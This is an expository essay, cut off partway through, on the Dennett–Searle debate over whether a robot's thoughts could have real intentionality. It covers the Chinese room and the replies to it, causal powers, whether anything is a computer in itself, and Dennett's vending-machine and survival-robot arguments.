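# Dennett and Searle on whether a robot's thoughts could mean as much as ours

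## What the dispute is about

Daniel Dennett and John Searle were American philosophers who argued with each other from 1980 onwards about whether a machine could have a mind. Dennett taught at Tufts University and Searle at the University of California, Berkeley. Both had studied at Oxford, Dennett under Gilbert Ryle, whose account of the mind started from behaviour. Searle also wrote on language and social institutions. Dennett died in 2024 and Searle on 17 September 2025 (Kuhn, 2025).

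The dispute concerns a robot that does everything a person does. Dennett held that such a robot's thoughts would be about things just as much as ours are, because natural selection made us much as engineers would make the robot. Searle held that running a program, however good, gives a machine neither thoughts nor feelings. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) called human beings machines that think, and allowed that a man-made machine could think too if it had the causal powers of the brain, meaning whatever it is about brains that produces minds. He rejected the thesis that the right program is enough, which he called "strong AI". His position is often overstated. Semafor's *'Chinese room' philosopher John Searle dies* (2025), for instance, says he argued that AI could never be conscious.

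### Aboutness

Intentionality is the philosophers' word for aboutness. A belief can be about icebergs and a film can be about Paris, but icebergs and Paris are not about anything. These examples come from *Intentionality*, an encyclopedia entry by Dennett and the philosopher John Haugeland (1987). The word goes back to a Latin verb for pointing or aiming, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing it with "intention" in the everyday sense. Intending to go to the cinema has intentionality, but so does believing that the film starts at eight, or dreading it.

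Aboutness is an unusual relation because its object need not exist. Nobody can sit on a chair that doesn't exist, but people have believed in Poseidon, and anyone can want a two-ton diamond whether or not there is one. Aboutness also depends on how the object is described. Dennett and Haugeland imagine that Jones is the Mad Strangler. Anyone who sits next to Jones also sits next to the Mad Strangler, but a man can hope that Jones will marry his sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will.

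In the nineteenth century, Franz Brentano revived the medieval term "intentionality" for the property of being about something. He thought that no physical thing could have this property, so minds could not be physical. Dennett and Searle both rejected this view and took minds to be part of the natural world, but each suspected the other of dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the physical body.

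### A belief, a map and a thermostat

A driver in California believes that Sacramento lies north-east of San Francisco, and her map shows the same thing. She says that the thermostat in her hall thinks the house is too cold.

A person's belief about Sacramento seems to be about the city without anyone having to read or use the belief. This is called original intentionality, which is aboutness that does not derive from any other thing or purpose. A map of Sacramento is also literally about the city, but only because people drew it and use it as a map. It has derived intentionality, as a shopping list does. In a thermostat, a strip of metal bends as the air cools and closes a switch. Saying that the thermostat "thinks" something is a convenient way of talking, called as-if intentionality.

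In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle drew the same distinctions with three sentences about thirst. "I am thirsty" reports a real state of the speaker. "My lawn is thirsty" is a figure of speech. "*J'ai grand soif* means that I am very thirsty" is literally true, but the French words have that meaning only because French speakers use them that way. Searle insisted that as-if intentionality is no more a kind of intentionality than a toy gun is a kind of gun. He admitted that some cases, such as fleas and grasshoppers, are hard to classify.

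Part of the dispute is over which things have beliefs at all. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1979 that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle thinks this result refutes any theory that implies it. Dennett approaches minds through the intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. One can take this stance towards a thermostat as well as a person, so it is not obvious where Dennett could draw Searle's line between things that really have beliefs and things that don't, or whether he would want to.

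Computers seem at first to have only derived intentionality, as a map does. Haugeland's example is an encyclopedia loaded into a computer so that users can type in questions and get answers. A naive user might think a person was answering, but the tool is still a reference work, and its answers get their meaning from the people who compile and consult it. A chess computer has a goal of sorts, to win, but its makers gave it that goal. Extending this reasoning to the most sophisticated robot imaginable suggests that its states, too, could only ever have derived intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland call this a persuasive theme but add that "it is not really an argument". Dennett accepted that the robot's intentionality would be derived, but said that ours is too, even when a person remembers a shopping list instead of writing it down.

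### "Original" and "intrinsic"

Searle drew another contrast, which he applied to much more than minds. Some features of the world, such as mass, exist whatever anyone thinks of them, and he called these intrinsic or observer-independent. Others, such as being money, exist only relative to users or observers, and he called these observer-relative. Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, gives a rough test, which is whether the fact could have existed if there had never been any conscious agents. The pull between the earth and the moon could have existed without them. A twenty-dollar bill could not have been money, because its physics and chemistry don't make it money unless people treat it as money. Its value still isn't a matter of opinion, and anyone who thinks the bill is worthless is mistaken.

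The test is rough because thoughts wouldn't exist without conscious agents, so they fail it too. But Searle says that when I think this paper is money, the fact that I think so doesn't depend on anyone else's view of me. He therefore counts mental states as observer-independent, even though they need a mind to exist.

"Original" and "intrinsic" mean different things. Original means not borrowed, and intrinsic, in the sense just given, means there regardless of observers. Moonlight is borrowed but intrinsic, because it comes from the sun but is there whether or not anyone is looking. The value of money is original but not intrinsic. A cheque borrows its value from the money in an account, and that money doesn't draw on a further account, but it would be worth nothing if everyone stopped accepting it. Aboutness could be like moonlight. If our thoughts somehow got their meaning from natural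 selection, that meaning would be borrowed, but it could still be a plain fact about us that our thoughts have it.

Both sides blur two claims: that human thoughts are really about things, and that they don't get their meaning from anything else. Dennett and Haugeland write of the intuition that mental intentionality is "somehow original or intrinsic", as if the two words were interchangeable. Searle stipulated that "intrinsic" intentionality is both real, as opposed to as-if, and underived, unlike the intentionality of sentences and pictures. If someone showed that human thoughts get their meaning from something else, those thoughts might still really be about things. Proving that they are really about things also wouldn't prove that their meaning is underived.

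(There is a third use of "intrinsic", which Searle disowned. In ordinary speech it often means "not relational", so that the moon has its mass intrinsically but is a satellite only in relation to the earth. He did not mean to deny that thoughts involve relations.)

### Doing the same and feeling the same

Two things are functionally equivalent if they have states with the same causal links to input, other states and behaviour, whatever the things are made of. Injury causes pain, for example, and pain makes people wince, worry and wish it would stop. A robot functionally equivalent to a person would have a state with all of those causes and effects, perhaps in silicon. Matching behaviour is not enough for functional equivalence, because two machines can behave alike but work differently inside.

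Dennett and Searle came closest to discussing this directly in The New York Review of Books in June 1982. Dennett introduced the term "control powers" for the power to govern a body's behaviour in all its detail. He reported that Searle had conceded, in conversation, that a program running on a chip could in principle duplicate the control powers of a human brain. Dennett said that the body it controlled would then have a mind, in the only sense of the phrase that he thought made sense. Searle said that it need not. He pointed out that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed, and nobody infers that they work on the same principles. His comparison is about outward effects, so it leaves open what to say of a robot whose inner states play the same roles as ours.

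Consciousness here means felt experience. In the later exchange in The New York Review of Books, in December 1995, Searle reminded readers of an example, the way it feels to pinch your left forearm with your right hand. Consciousness starts when a person wakes from dreamless sleep or begins to dream, and it comes in degrees, from drowsy to wide awake. It doesn't require thinking about oneself. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imagined being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experience.

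Dennett was suspicious of this way of introducing the subject. He thought a good theory would overturn our confidence that we know what we mean by "that feeling." Searle took this as a denial that consciousness exists.

### Three questions about one robot

We can now ask three separate questions about a functionally equivalent robot. Would it be conscious? Would its states mean anything? Does it matter that engineers built it, whereas we evolved?

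An answer to one of these questions doesn't automatically settle the others. Searle thought that a pain is conscious without being about anything, so in his view there can be experience without aboutness. Whether there can be aboutness with no experience at all is much more contested. A person could also believe that the robot is conscious and still think that its states lack the meaning ours have, because they have the wrong origins.

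Dennett held that the robot would be conscious, that its states would have meaning, and that being built in a workshop would not count against it. In 1995 he wrote that Darwin III, a simulation by the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, had "intentionality as real as any on the planet". Searle held that the program would supply neither consciousness nor meaning, though he accepted that an artefact with the right causal powers could have both. Evolution comes into the argument because Dennett used it as a premise about us. His main thought experiment is the survival robot, a machine built to keep a hibernating person alive for centuries, and he meant readers to see that they stand to their genes as the robot stands to that person.

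A phrase like "a robot with intentions and consciousness" can also mean two things. It can mean a machine that does everything a conscious being does, such as making plans, avoiding damage and saying that its arm hurts, which leaves open whether it feels anything. Or it can mean a machine that is stipulated to have experience. The remaining questions are then whether its thoughts mean anything and whether its history matters.

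Searle could accept a robot stipulated to be conscious without changing his position, as long as nobody claimed that its program alone made it conscious. He had doubts about a robot that merely did everything we do. Dennett saw no difference between the two, because he thought a machine that did everything we do, with the right organisation inside, would already have all the consciousness there is to have. Readers can therefore easily agree with one of them about one robot and think they have also agreed with him about the other robot.

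### The exchanges, 1980 to 1995

The dispute began in September 1980, when *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* together with replies from more than two dozen critics. The article introduced the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. Dennett (1980) replied in *The milk of human intentionality*.

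Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter then reprinted Searle's article in an anthology, *The Mind's I*, with a rebuttal. Searle reviewed the book in April 1982 and accused them of fabricating a quotation. In the June exchange in *The New York Review of Books*, Dennett admitted that they had written "a few slips of paper" five times where Searle had written "bits of paper", but denied that this affected their case.

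In 1987 Dennett published *The Intentional Stance*, which contains the survival robot thought experiment and a chapter attacking all three premises of a formal version of Searle's argument. Searle eventually replied that Dennett had misread him in that chapter as talking about conscious understanding, when his point was about meaning, conscious or not. Dennett reviewed Searle's 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* in the *Journal of Philosophy* in April 1993 and, by his own description, listed case after case of Searle ignoring or misrepresenting his critics.

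Dennett returned to the survival robot in 1995, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, a book about natural selection for general readers. That November, in *The Mystery of Consciousness*, Searle (1995) reviewed Dennett's earlier book *Consciousness Explained* alongside works by Edelman, Francis Crick and others, and in December the two men argued again in The New York Review of Books. Dennett complained that Searle had ignored seven of his published criticisms, and listed eight years in which they had appeared. Searle said he hadn't known there were so many. They also disagreed about what the dispute was, since Dennett thought it was about how to study the mind and Searle thought it was about whether what they were meant to be studying exists.

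## Searle's case: running a program does not give a robot meaning

### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one kind of story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. If you ask people whether he ate the hamburger, they say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's programs could do the same because they held a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts concluded that the machine literally understood the story, and that its program explained how people understand stories.

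Searle tested these claims by imagining himself doing the computer's job. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch with those in another. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes and follows the rules to work out which ones to send back. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, the rules a program, and the symbols he sends back answers, but he doesn't know this. After enough practice, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way.

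The Chinese and English answers seem equally good to someone outside. But Searle understands the English and not a word of the Chinese, even though he has everything for the Chinese that a computer running the program has. So a computer doesn't understand the stories just by running the program either. He was more cautious about whether programs explain human understanding, saying he hadn't proved that they don't but that nobody had given a reason to think they do.

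Searle allows the program to be as good as anyone likes, even good enough to pass for a Chinese speaker. In 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper complained that such a program was science fiction and that nobody could learn much from imagining one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* discusses this alongside the arrival of language models, which have made the complaint obsolete. Their fluency doesn't refute Searle, though, because he already grants that the program answers fluently.

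### The three premises

The room illustrates a more general argument, which Searle restated in 1995 with three premises:

1. Programs consist only of syntax.
2. Minds have semantic contents.
3. Syntax is neither the same thing as semantics nor enough to produce it.

Searle concluded that programs are not minds. In his argument, syntax means the shapes of symbols and the rules for manipulating them, and semantics means what the symbols are about.

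A program is a set of rules for changing symbols according to their shape, so it seems syntactical by definition. But nobody thinks that a program has a mind when it isn't running. The dispute is about running programs, which are physical processes in which some events cause others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Chalmers made this point with a parody: recipes are syntactical, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake.

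Searle partly answered this in 1980. He pointed out that the same program can run on silicon, on water pipes, or on small stones and a roll of toilet paper, so whatever a particular material contributes doesn't come from the program. A recipe, by contrast, specifies ingredients such as flour and butter. But all these machines share a pattern of causes and effects as well as symbols, and calling the program "syntactical" doesn't settle whether that pattern could be enough for meaning.

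The premise that minds have a semantics seems the safest, because people plainly have thoughts about hamburgers. But the argument works only if "semantics" means the same thing throughout. Searle accepts that a computer's symbols mean something to the people who program and use it, and if that kind of meaning counted, computers would have a semantics too. So he needs "semantics" to mean original intentionality, and Dennett held that not even human thoughts have that.

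The Chinese room supports the remaining premise, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. This is easy to accept for the formal systems that logicians study, where the rules for the symbols are set before anyone decides what the symbols stand for. But Searle needs the premise to hold for every program on every machine, however the machine connects to the world, and one example of a man following a rule book is weak support for such a general claim.

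The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. Waving a magnet does make electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see them. The Churchlands agreed that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they thought Searle was relying on our ignorance of how meaning arises when he said that no such system could.

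### The robot reply

Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen and eaten one, but a computer without a body has done neither. At Yale, Searle heard the natural suggestion to put the computer in a robot with a television camera to see with and arms and legs to act with. The robot would walk about, hammer nails, eat and drink. On this view, its symbols would then be connected to real things, so it would understand what they mean.

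Searle first pointed out that anyone who makes the robot reply has given up the idea that thinking is only symbol manipulation, since the reply adds causal relations with the outside world. This is a fair point against strong AI as he defined it, but a weaker one against Dennett, whose claim is about a computer that runs a body.

Searle then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols that reach him now come from the camera, and some of the symbols he sends out move the robot's arms and legs, but he doesn't know this. A symbol caused by a hamburger means no more to him than any other, so the camera only gives him more symbols to process. He concluded that the robot has no thoughts about anything and is "simply moving about as a result of its electrical wiring and its program".

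The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied to Searle in 1980. He agreed that running a program isn't enough for having beliefs, but he thought a computer could have them if it had the right causal connections to the world. Connections that run through a little man in the robot's head, he thought, were obviously not the right ones. In his view, Searle had shown that one peculiar kind of connection fails and had wrongly inferred that every kind must fail. The weakness in Fodor's reply is that he couldn't say what the right connections are, and he spent much of the next two decades trying to.

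It's also unclear why the man's knowledge should matter. Around 1980 many philosophers, including Hilary Putnam, were coming to think that a word's meaning depends partly on its causal connections to things outside the speaker's head. Searle never accepted this view, but if it is right, a symbol in the robot could mean "hamburger" because hamburgers reliably cause it, and the man's ignorance would matter no more than a single nerve cell's.

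The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is odd to focus on the man inside the robot. If someone asked the robot in Chinese what it sees, it might say that it sees an old friend, while Searle, asked in English by phone, would complain about the same four walls. If the robot smashed up Tokyo, Searle wouldn't be guilty of anything, because he didn't know it was happening.

Searle also considered the best robot his critics could offer, with a brain-shaped computer in its head, programmed with all the synapses of a human brain, and behaviour that nobody can tell from a person's. He agreed that we couldn't resist crediting this robot with thoughts if we knew nothing more about it. We credit dogs and monkeys with thoughts too, partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and partly because their eyes, noses and skin resemble ours. But if we learned that the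 robot's behaviour came entirely from a formal program, he said, we would drop the idea that it had a mind and regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy".

This last step is weaker than it looks. Even if neuroscientists one day explain everything a dog does by describing its nerve cells, we shouldn't conclude that the dog never had a mind. Searle would say that nerve cells produce the dog's mind and that a program can't produce one. He may be right, but then his argument rests on what nerve cells can do, and a mechanical explanation of the robot's behaviour adds little to it.

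### The systems reply

Other critics argued that the whole system understands Chinese, even if the man in the room does not. In their view, the man is like a computer's central processor, one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle called this the systems reply.

Searle answered by imagining that the man memorises the rules and the symbols and does all the calculations in his head. The man can even leave the room and work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. According to Searle, the system therefore can't understand it either, since it is "just a part of him".

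Some critics think that the man would then have two minds in one head. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, David Cole imagines Searle in the man's place, being asked in Chinese how tall he is, what he had for breakfast and what he thinks of Mao. The answers wouldn't be Searle's or reflect his memories or opinions. So if anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, and his failure to understand them doesn't show that no one does.

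Searle had anticipated something like this, and said that the part of him that speaks English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another. But this describes what the man knows about the Chinese symbols, which nobody disputes. His critics wanted to know whether the Chinese part understands something that the man doesn't.

Searle also objected that the systems reply would attribute understanding to far too many things. At some level of description, a stomach processes information, with inputs, outputs and any number of programs in between, yet nobody thinks that stomachs understand anything. Saying that a stomach takes in food rather than information doesn't help, because the Chinese isn't information to the man in the room either, and only the people outside treat it as such.

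Dennett's version of the systems reply relied on the difference between a person and the person's parts. In 1980 he said that he understands English and his brain doesn't. Searle replied that this was as implausible as saying that he digests pizza and his stomach doesn't. In the June 1982 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Dennett answered that a stomach may digest pizza, but it is the person who *enjoys* it, and searching inside the person for a part that does is futile. He thought that Searle was making the same mistake in reverse, by denying that the whole system understands Chinese because no part of it does. He also thought that Searle's talk of a man and "bits of paper" made the system sound trivially small, and suggested imagining a man together with the Library of Congress and its staff.

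Searle said he had never argued from the parts to the whole. He accepted that there are different levels, but said that neither the man nor the system, even one as big as the Library of Congress, has any way of attaching meaning to the symbols.

Dennett is right that a system can do things that none of its parts can. The memorising man avoids this objection, because the system is now part of him. But we still can't safely infer that the system doesn't understand because the man doesn't, since a part of him can do things he is unaware of, as when his heart pumps blood at a rate he doesn't know. So neither the pizza nor the feat of memory settles the question. Searle reasonably asks how the symbols get their meaning, and Dennett didn't explain this in his letter.

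### "Fast Thinking"

Five years later, Dennett (1987) took a different approach in *Fast Thinking*. He distinguished two claims that he thought people were mixing up. Searle's claim is that no program by itself could produce mental states that are about things, as a brain does. The other is that no program could make an electronic computer control a body as quickly and intelligently as a brain does. Dennett thought Searle's claim was incoherent, but he thought the other might well be true and argued for it.

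Dennett's argument was about speed. An animal that can't work out what is going on around it in time to act isn't intelligent in any practical sense, however complex its brain. Most computers in 1987 did one thing at a time, while a brain does millions of things at once. Dennett cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, a hundred thousand times as many as the parallel computers of the day. If the molecules inside each nerve cell also process information, the true figure could be much higher, and perhaps only organic material could keep up. Dennett admitted that this part was speculative, but he was willing to bet that if he ever met a robot as quick-witted as C-3PO in *Star Wars*, it would have an organic brain controlling it.

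Supercomputers reached 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in 2008, so Dennett's bet looks worse now than when he made it, but his main point doesn't depend on it. He argued that the brain's chemistry could be essential, but only because it is fast. Suppose two machines run the same program, but one is made of beer cans and string and runs a million times slower. Only the fast one can guide a body through the world. Dennett was willing to say that the fast one was literally a mind and the slow one wasn't.

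A man looking up rules in a book would be too slow to keep a robot on its feet or steer it out of the way of a car, which is a good reason to distrust the picture of a man inside a robot. It's less clear that speed has anything to do with meaning. The philosopher Tim Maudlin thought that even extreme slowness doesn't rule out thinking. If we met aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages. Dennett could reply that the relevant speed is relative to one's surroundings. But the Chinese room would then be fast enough for someone who wrote to it by post and was happy to wait years for a reply, and Searle would still say that nobody in the room understood the letters.

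Dennett also rejected all three premises. He disputed the premise that programs are purely syntactical, pointing out that courts were still arguing over whether two programs that do the same thing are the same program. If a program's identity depends partly on how it is embodied, it isn't purely formal. He disputed the premise that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, saying that running the right program fast enough does give a machine derived intentionality, and that nothing has any other kind of meaning. As for the premise that minds have contents, he rejected it only in the sense he took Searle to intend, in which the contents are intrinsic and the subject has special access to them.

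The point about courts is minor, since Searle can stipulate that by "program" he means the formal part. The other two objections depend on the claim that there is no original intentionality. Dennett argued for that claim in the preceding chapter of the same book, so "Fast Thinking" doesn't refute Searle on its own.

Dennett suspected that the three premises were irrelevant. He thought Searle's real subject was consciousness, and that the Chinese room persuades people because they imagine what it would be like to be the man inside. Searle rejected this reading. In the December 1995 exchange in The New York Review of Books, he also accused Dennett of behaviourism, for assuming that anything that behaves as if it has mental states must have them.

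The charge that Dennett is a behaviourist is only partly fair. In "Fast Thinking", he counted anything other people could observe as behaviour, including what goes on in a person's gut or RNA, so he wasn't ignoring what happens inside. But he did assume that whatever makes something a mind must be observable by others. Dennett has a point about the role of consciousness in the thought experiment. Searle supports the claim that the man doesn't understand by saying that it seems obvious to him, but this is evidence about what he is aware of, and it wouldn't reveal an understanding he wasn't aware of, if such a thing is possible.

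### Thirsty beer cans

In his April 1982 review, Searle imagined a program that simulates thirst and ends by printing out that the computer is thirsty. He thought nobody would take this as the slightest evidence that it really was. Since a program can run on any hardware, he then imagined running the same one on beer cans, connected by levers and powered by windmills, until a can pops up with "I am thirsty" written on it. In the June exchange in The New York Review of Books, he stressed that a believer in strong AI must accept that the cans are thirsty, not just that they might be for all we know, because on that view the program is sufficient for thirst.

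Searle distinguished simulating a process, which reproduces its form, from duplicating it, which reproduces what it does. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood, and Searle saw no reason to treat simulated thinking differently. He didn't think a more detailed simulation would produce thoughts either. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The right answers come out, but in Searle's view the pipes copy only the order in which the nerve cells fire, not their ability to produce thoughts.

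Fire is a convenient example because a simulated fire is obviously not a fire. But Dennett pointed out that a program can control an oil refinery, and that this is real control, not a simulation of it. A computer that simulates someone adding two numbers also adds them. So we need to know whether understanding is more like burning or more like adding, and the beer-can example doesn't settle that.

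Thirst is also a slightly unfair test of meaning, because being thirsty involves a feeling, and it's hard to believe that beer cans feel anything. Suppose the cans controlled a robot that went looking for water whenever its tank ran low. Someone could deny that the robot felt thirsty and still think that some of its states were about water.

### Causal powers and control powers

Searle allowed that an artefact could think because "if you can exactly duplicate the causes, you can duplicate the effects". The simplest way would be to build a nervous system like ours, but a different chemistry might also work. Martians might have thoughts even though their brains were made of different stuff. He compared the question to whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis, which is for scientists to answer. In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, he denied ever having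 said that a computer couldn't be conscious because it was made of transistors. His point was that brains cause consciousness, so anything else that causes it must also have the relevant causal powers.

As it stands, this rules out very little. Yet Searle wrote in 1980 that water pipes and toilet paper are "the wrong kind of stuff" for having thoughts about anything. He may be right, but he hadn't identified the powers that matter, so it's hard to see how he knew that water pipes lack them while leaving the question open for Martians.

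In 1982 Dennett challenged Searle to say what these powers do. If a chip with all the brain's control powers could still fail to produce a mind, as Searle held, then the brain must have other causal powers that make no difference even to what people say about their own feelings. Dennett asked where their physical effects would show up. Other people must be able to detect physical effects, at least in principle. If only the person who has these effects can detect them, they don't sound physical, and Searle begins to look like a dualist. Dennett said that anything with all the relevant causal powers of food is food, and he thought that anything with all the brain's control powers was a working brain.

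Searle replied that nothing mysterious was going on. Brain processes cause thirst, and thirst is itself a feature of the brain at a higher level than the single nerve cell. In the same way, the behaviour of molecules makes water liquid, and liquidity isn't an extra juice that the molecules secrete. He relied on his comparison with the steam and electric locomotives to answer the question about the robot.

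This is enough to answer the accusation of dualism. A brain and a chip with the same control powers would differ physically in many ways that instruments could detect, just as only one of the locomotives has a boiler. Searle can say that some of those differences matter for having a mind without invoking anything supernatural. But he hasn't explained how to find out which ones do. The example of liquidity doesn't help him, because anyone can check whether something is liquid by trying to pour it.

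Searle called it an empirical question whether silicon could produce intentionality, but also said that control powers were irrelevant to the answer. In 1987 Dennett asked how Searle could then know that all human brains produce it. Perhaps left-handed people's brains only mimic the control powers of brains that do. Searle could reply that left-handers' brains are so similar to everyone else's that the suggestion is silly, and this seems right. But that reply works only for things that closely resemble us, which the robot does not.

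### Whether anything is a computer in itself

In the Chinese room argument, Searle granted that a computer manipulates symbols and denied only that the symbols mean anything to it. By 1990 he thought that he had conceded too much. He now argued that even the syntax is observer-relative, as money is. The ones and zeros in a computer are voltages that engineers have decided to treat as ones and zeros. Searle wrote in 1995 that his window was a very simple computer on the same terms, with open as 1 and closed as 0.

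In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle gave a more extreme example. He argued that the wall behind him is running Wordstar, an early word processor, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall matches the program's structure. A big enough wall is running every program, including any that the brain runs. He also argued that a carburettor can be made of brass or steel but not pigeons, because it has to have a certain physical effect, whereas a computer can be made of anything to which someone can assign ones and zeros.

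Searle concluded that strong AI isn't even false. If nothing is a computer except relative to an interpreter, then nobody could discover that the brain is one, and running a program can't be the hidden fact that gives us minds. He made an exception for a person who consciously works through a calculation, since that person really follows rules. But in the Chinese room argument he had said that a computer does just what the man in the room does, which is hard to reconcile with his later view that only the man follows rules.

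Chalmers gave the best-known answer. He responded first to the Wordstar wall (Chalmers 1995) and a year later to Putnam's more careful version of the argument, which concerns finite-state automata. We define such a machine by listing its possible states and saying which state follows each one. Putnam claimed that every ordinary object runs every such machine. For example, a rock's exact physical condition never repeats between 12:00 and 12:07, so we can give each of the seven minutes its own state. If we want the rock to run a machine that alternates between A and B, we label its states in the odd minutes A and those in the even minutes B. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the machine would.

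Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objected that these labels only record what the rock happened to do. A system runs a program only if it *would* go from A to B whenever it was in A, even if its surroundings had been a little different, and only if it also has the right transitions for states it never reaches. By this standard Searle's wall isn't running Wordstar, because a machine running Wordstar would have shown a different letter if someone had pressed a different key, and no key would have had this effect on the wall.

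Chalmers conceded that his requirement is easy to meet for machines that take no input, since any object with a clock and a dial will run all of them. He therefore turned to machines whose states have many parts, each of which has to match a separate part of the physical system. Very few objects satisfy that. Mark Bishop (2002) objected in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that over a limited period, every object at least goes through the same sequence of states as a program does on one particular run. That is a problem for anyone who thinks having a mind depends only on what a system actually does, and not on what it would have done in other circumstances.

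Searle had already allowed that a stricter definition of computation could probably stop walls from running Wordstar. He thought this missed the deeper problem, because someone still has to interpret the physical states as symbols. We might find objects in nature shaped like chairs, he said, but they wouldn't function as chairs until somebody used them that way. He accepted, though, that we could find patterns of events in the brain with the same structure as a program. Chalmers's conditions describe such patterns without mentioning an observer. So a defender of the robot can accept Searle's use of the words "syntax" and "computation", and still say that the robot's thoughts get their meaning from the causal pattern itself and its connections to the world.

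## Dennett's case: our meaning is derived too

In the autumn of 1985, Dennett, Jerry Fodor and some other philosophers were discussing how a thought can be mistaken. Dennett suggested starting with a very simple mistake, a vending machine that accepts a worthless bit of metal as a coin. Fodor said at once that the example was irrelevant, because Searle was right that such artefacts have only derived intentionality. This surprised Dennett, because Fodor had attacked Searle's Chinese room argument in print and Dennett had assumed they agreed about artefacts too.

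In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) argued that people are in the same position as the vending machine. The essay had already appeared in 1987 as a chapter of *The Intentional Stance*. Dennett (1995) retold its two main stories, with some changes, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*.

Most people who think computers could have thoughts deny that a computer's meaning is borrowed from its programmer. Dennett accepts that it is borrowed and argues that people's meaning is borrowed too. In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, the philosopher Nanay (2006) calls this strategy surprising but sees an advantage in it, because if it works, nobody needs to know what actual computers can and can't do.

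### A vending machine in Panama

An American drinks machine contains a device that accepts quarters and rejects other things. Dennett called it a "two-bitser", after "two bits", slang for a quarter. When a quarter goes in, the device enters a physical state he labelled Q. We might say that Q "means" that a genuine US quarter has arrived. The quotation marks are there because nobody supposes the device has thoughts.

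The device sometimes rejects good quarters, and it reliably accepts one kind of slug, or worthless disc. These slugs trigger Q for the same physical reasons that quarters do, so we can't tell from the physics alone that accepting a slug is a mistake. If someone described the device as a detector of quarters or slugs, it would have made no mistake. Dennett said that it counts as a quarter detector only because the people who design, own and use it want it to detect quarters. They put up with a few slugs because a better detector would cost more than it saved.

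Now suppose someone ships the device to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints made Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters. The two coins carry different designs but match in weight, thickness, diameter and metal, so a standard vending machine can't distinguish them. (Dennett checked this with a coin dealer.) In a Panamanian drinks machine, the device still accepts exactly what it did before, but its job is now to collect quarter-balboas, so a US quarter counts as a kind of slug.

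| What the device accepts | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Correct | Mistake |
| Panamanian quarter-balboa | Mistake | Correct |
| Slug | Mistake | Mistake |

Nothing inside the device has changed, and an engineer who took it apart could not tell it from one made to order for the Panamanian government. Yet the state that used to mean "US quarter" now means "quarter-balboa".

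It is harder to say when the meaning changed. Suppose the device has counted coins for ten years in America, and nobody resets its counter before the first quarter-balboa goes in. The device might have correctly detected a quarter-balboa, or it might have mistaken one for a US quarter. Dennett thought that this depends on how the device got there. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, then it gets the first one right, even though its counter was never reset. If it ended up in Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though later ones will mean something once people start to rely on it. In 1995 he added that these people need never decide what the device is for. They may just get used to using it, much as Darwin thought that people had changed their domestic animals by selection without meaning to.

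Searle and Fodor could accept all this because they thought the device "detects" things only metaphorically. They disagreed with Dennett when he applied the same rules to people. In his view, a person's inner states also get their meaning from their function, and where the function doesn't determine the meaning, there is no further fact to discover.

In 1995 Dennett introduced his argument about people with an example about frogs. A frog's eye responds to small dark moving things, which in the wild are nearly always flies. Dennett imagined a zoo without flies, where the keepers launch food pellets past the frogs instead. The frogs best at spotting pellets eat more and leave more offspring. After enough generations, the frogs' eyes have been selected for detecting pellets, although nobody can say exactly when this became true.

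After reading a draft of the essay, John McCarthy (1986) wrote to Dennett that it had really got to the bottom of the disagreement with Searle, but he thought examples like the vending machine were misleading, because a machine's behaviour rarely fits two interpretations equally well, and only when the problem has some symmetry. He compared this to secret codes, since a coded message of any real length almost never has two solutions that both make sense. He expected a reasonably elaborate robot to have only one sensible interpretation too.

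If McCarthy is right, a sophisticated robot couldn't easily acquire a new set of meanings by moving to another country. But that wouldn't settle whether its meanings are borrowed. Dennett addresses that question in his other story, about a robot far more sophisticated than a vending machine.

### The survival robot

Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to live that long is to hibernate in a capsule that will wake you in 2401. In the 1995 version, the capsule cools your body to a few degrees above absolute zero, and you might want to go because visitors from another galaxy are due that year. The capsule will need energy and protection for four hundred years. Your children will be dead by then, and you can't count on distant descendants to take an interest, so you need a system that will look after the capsule without any help.

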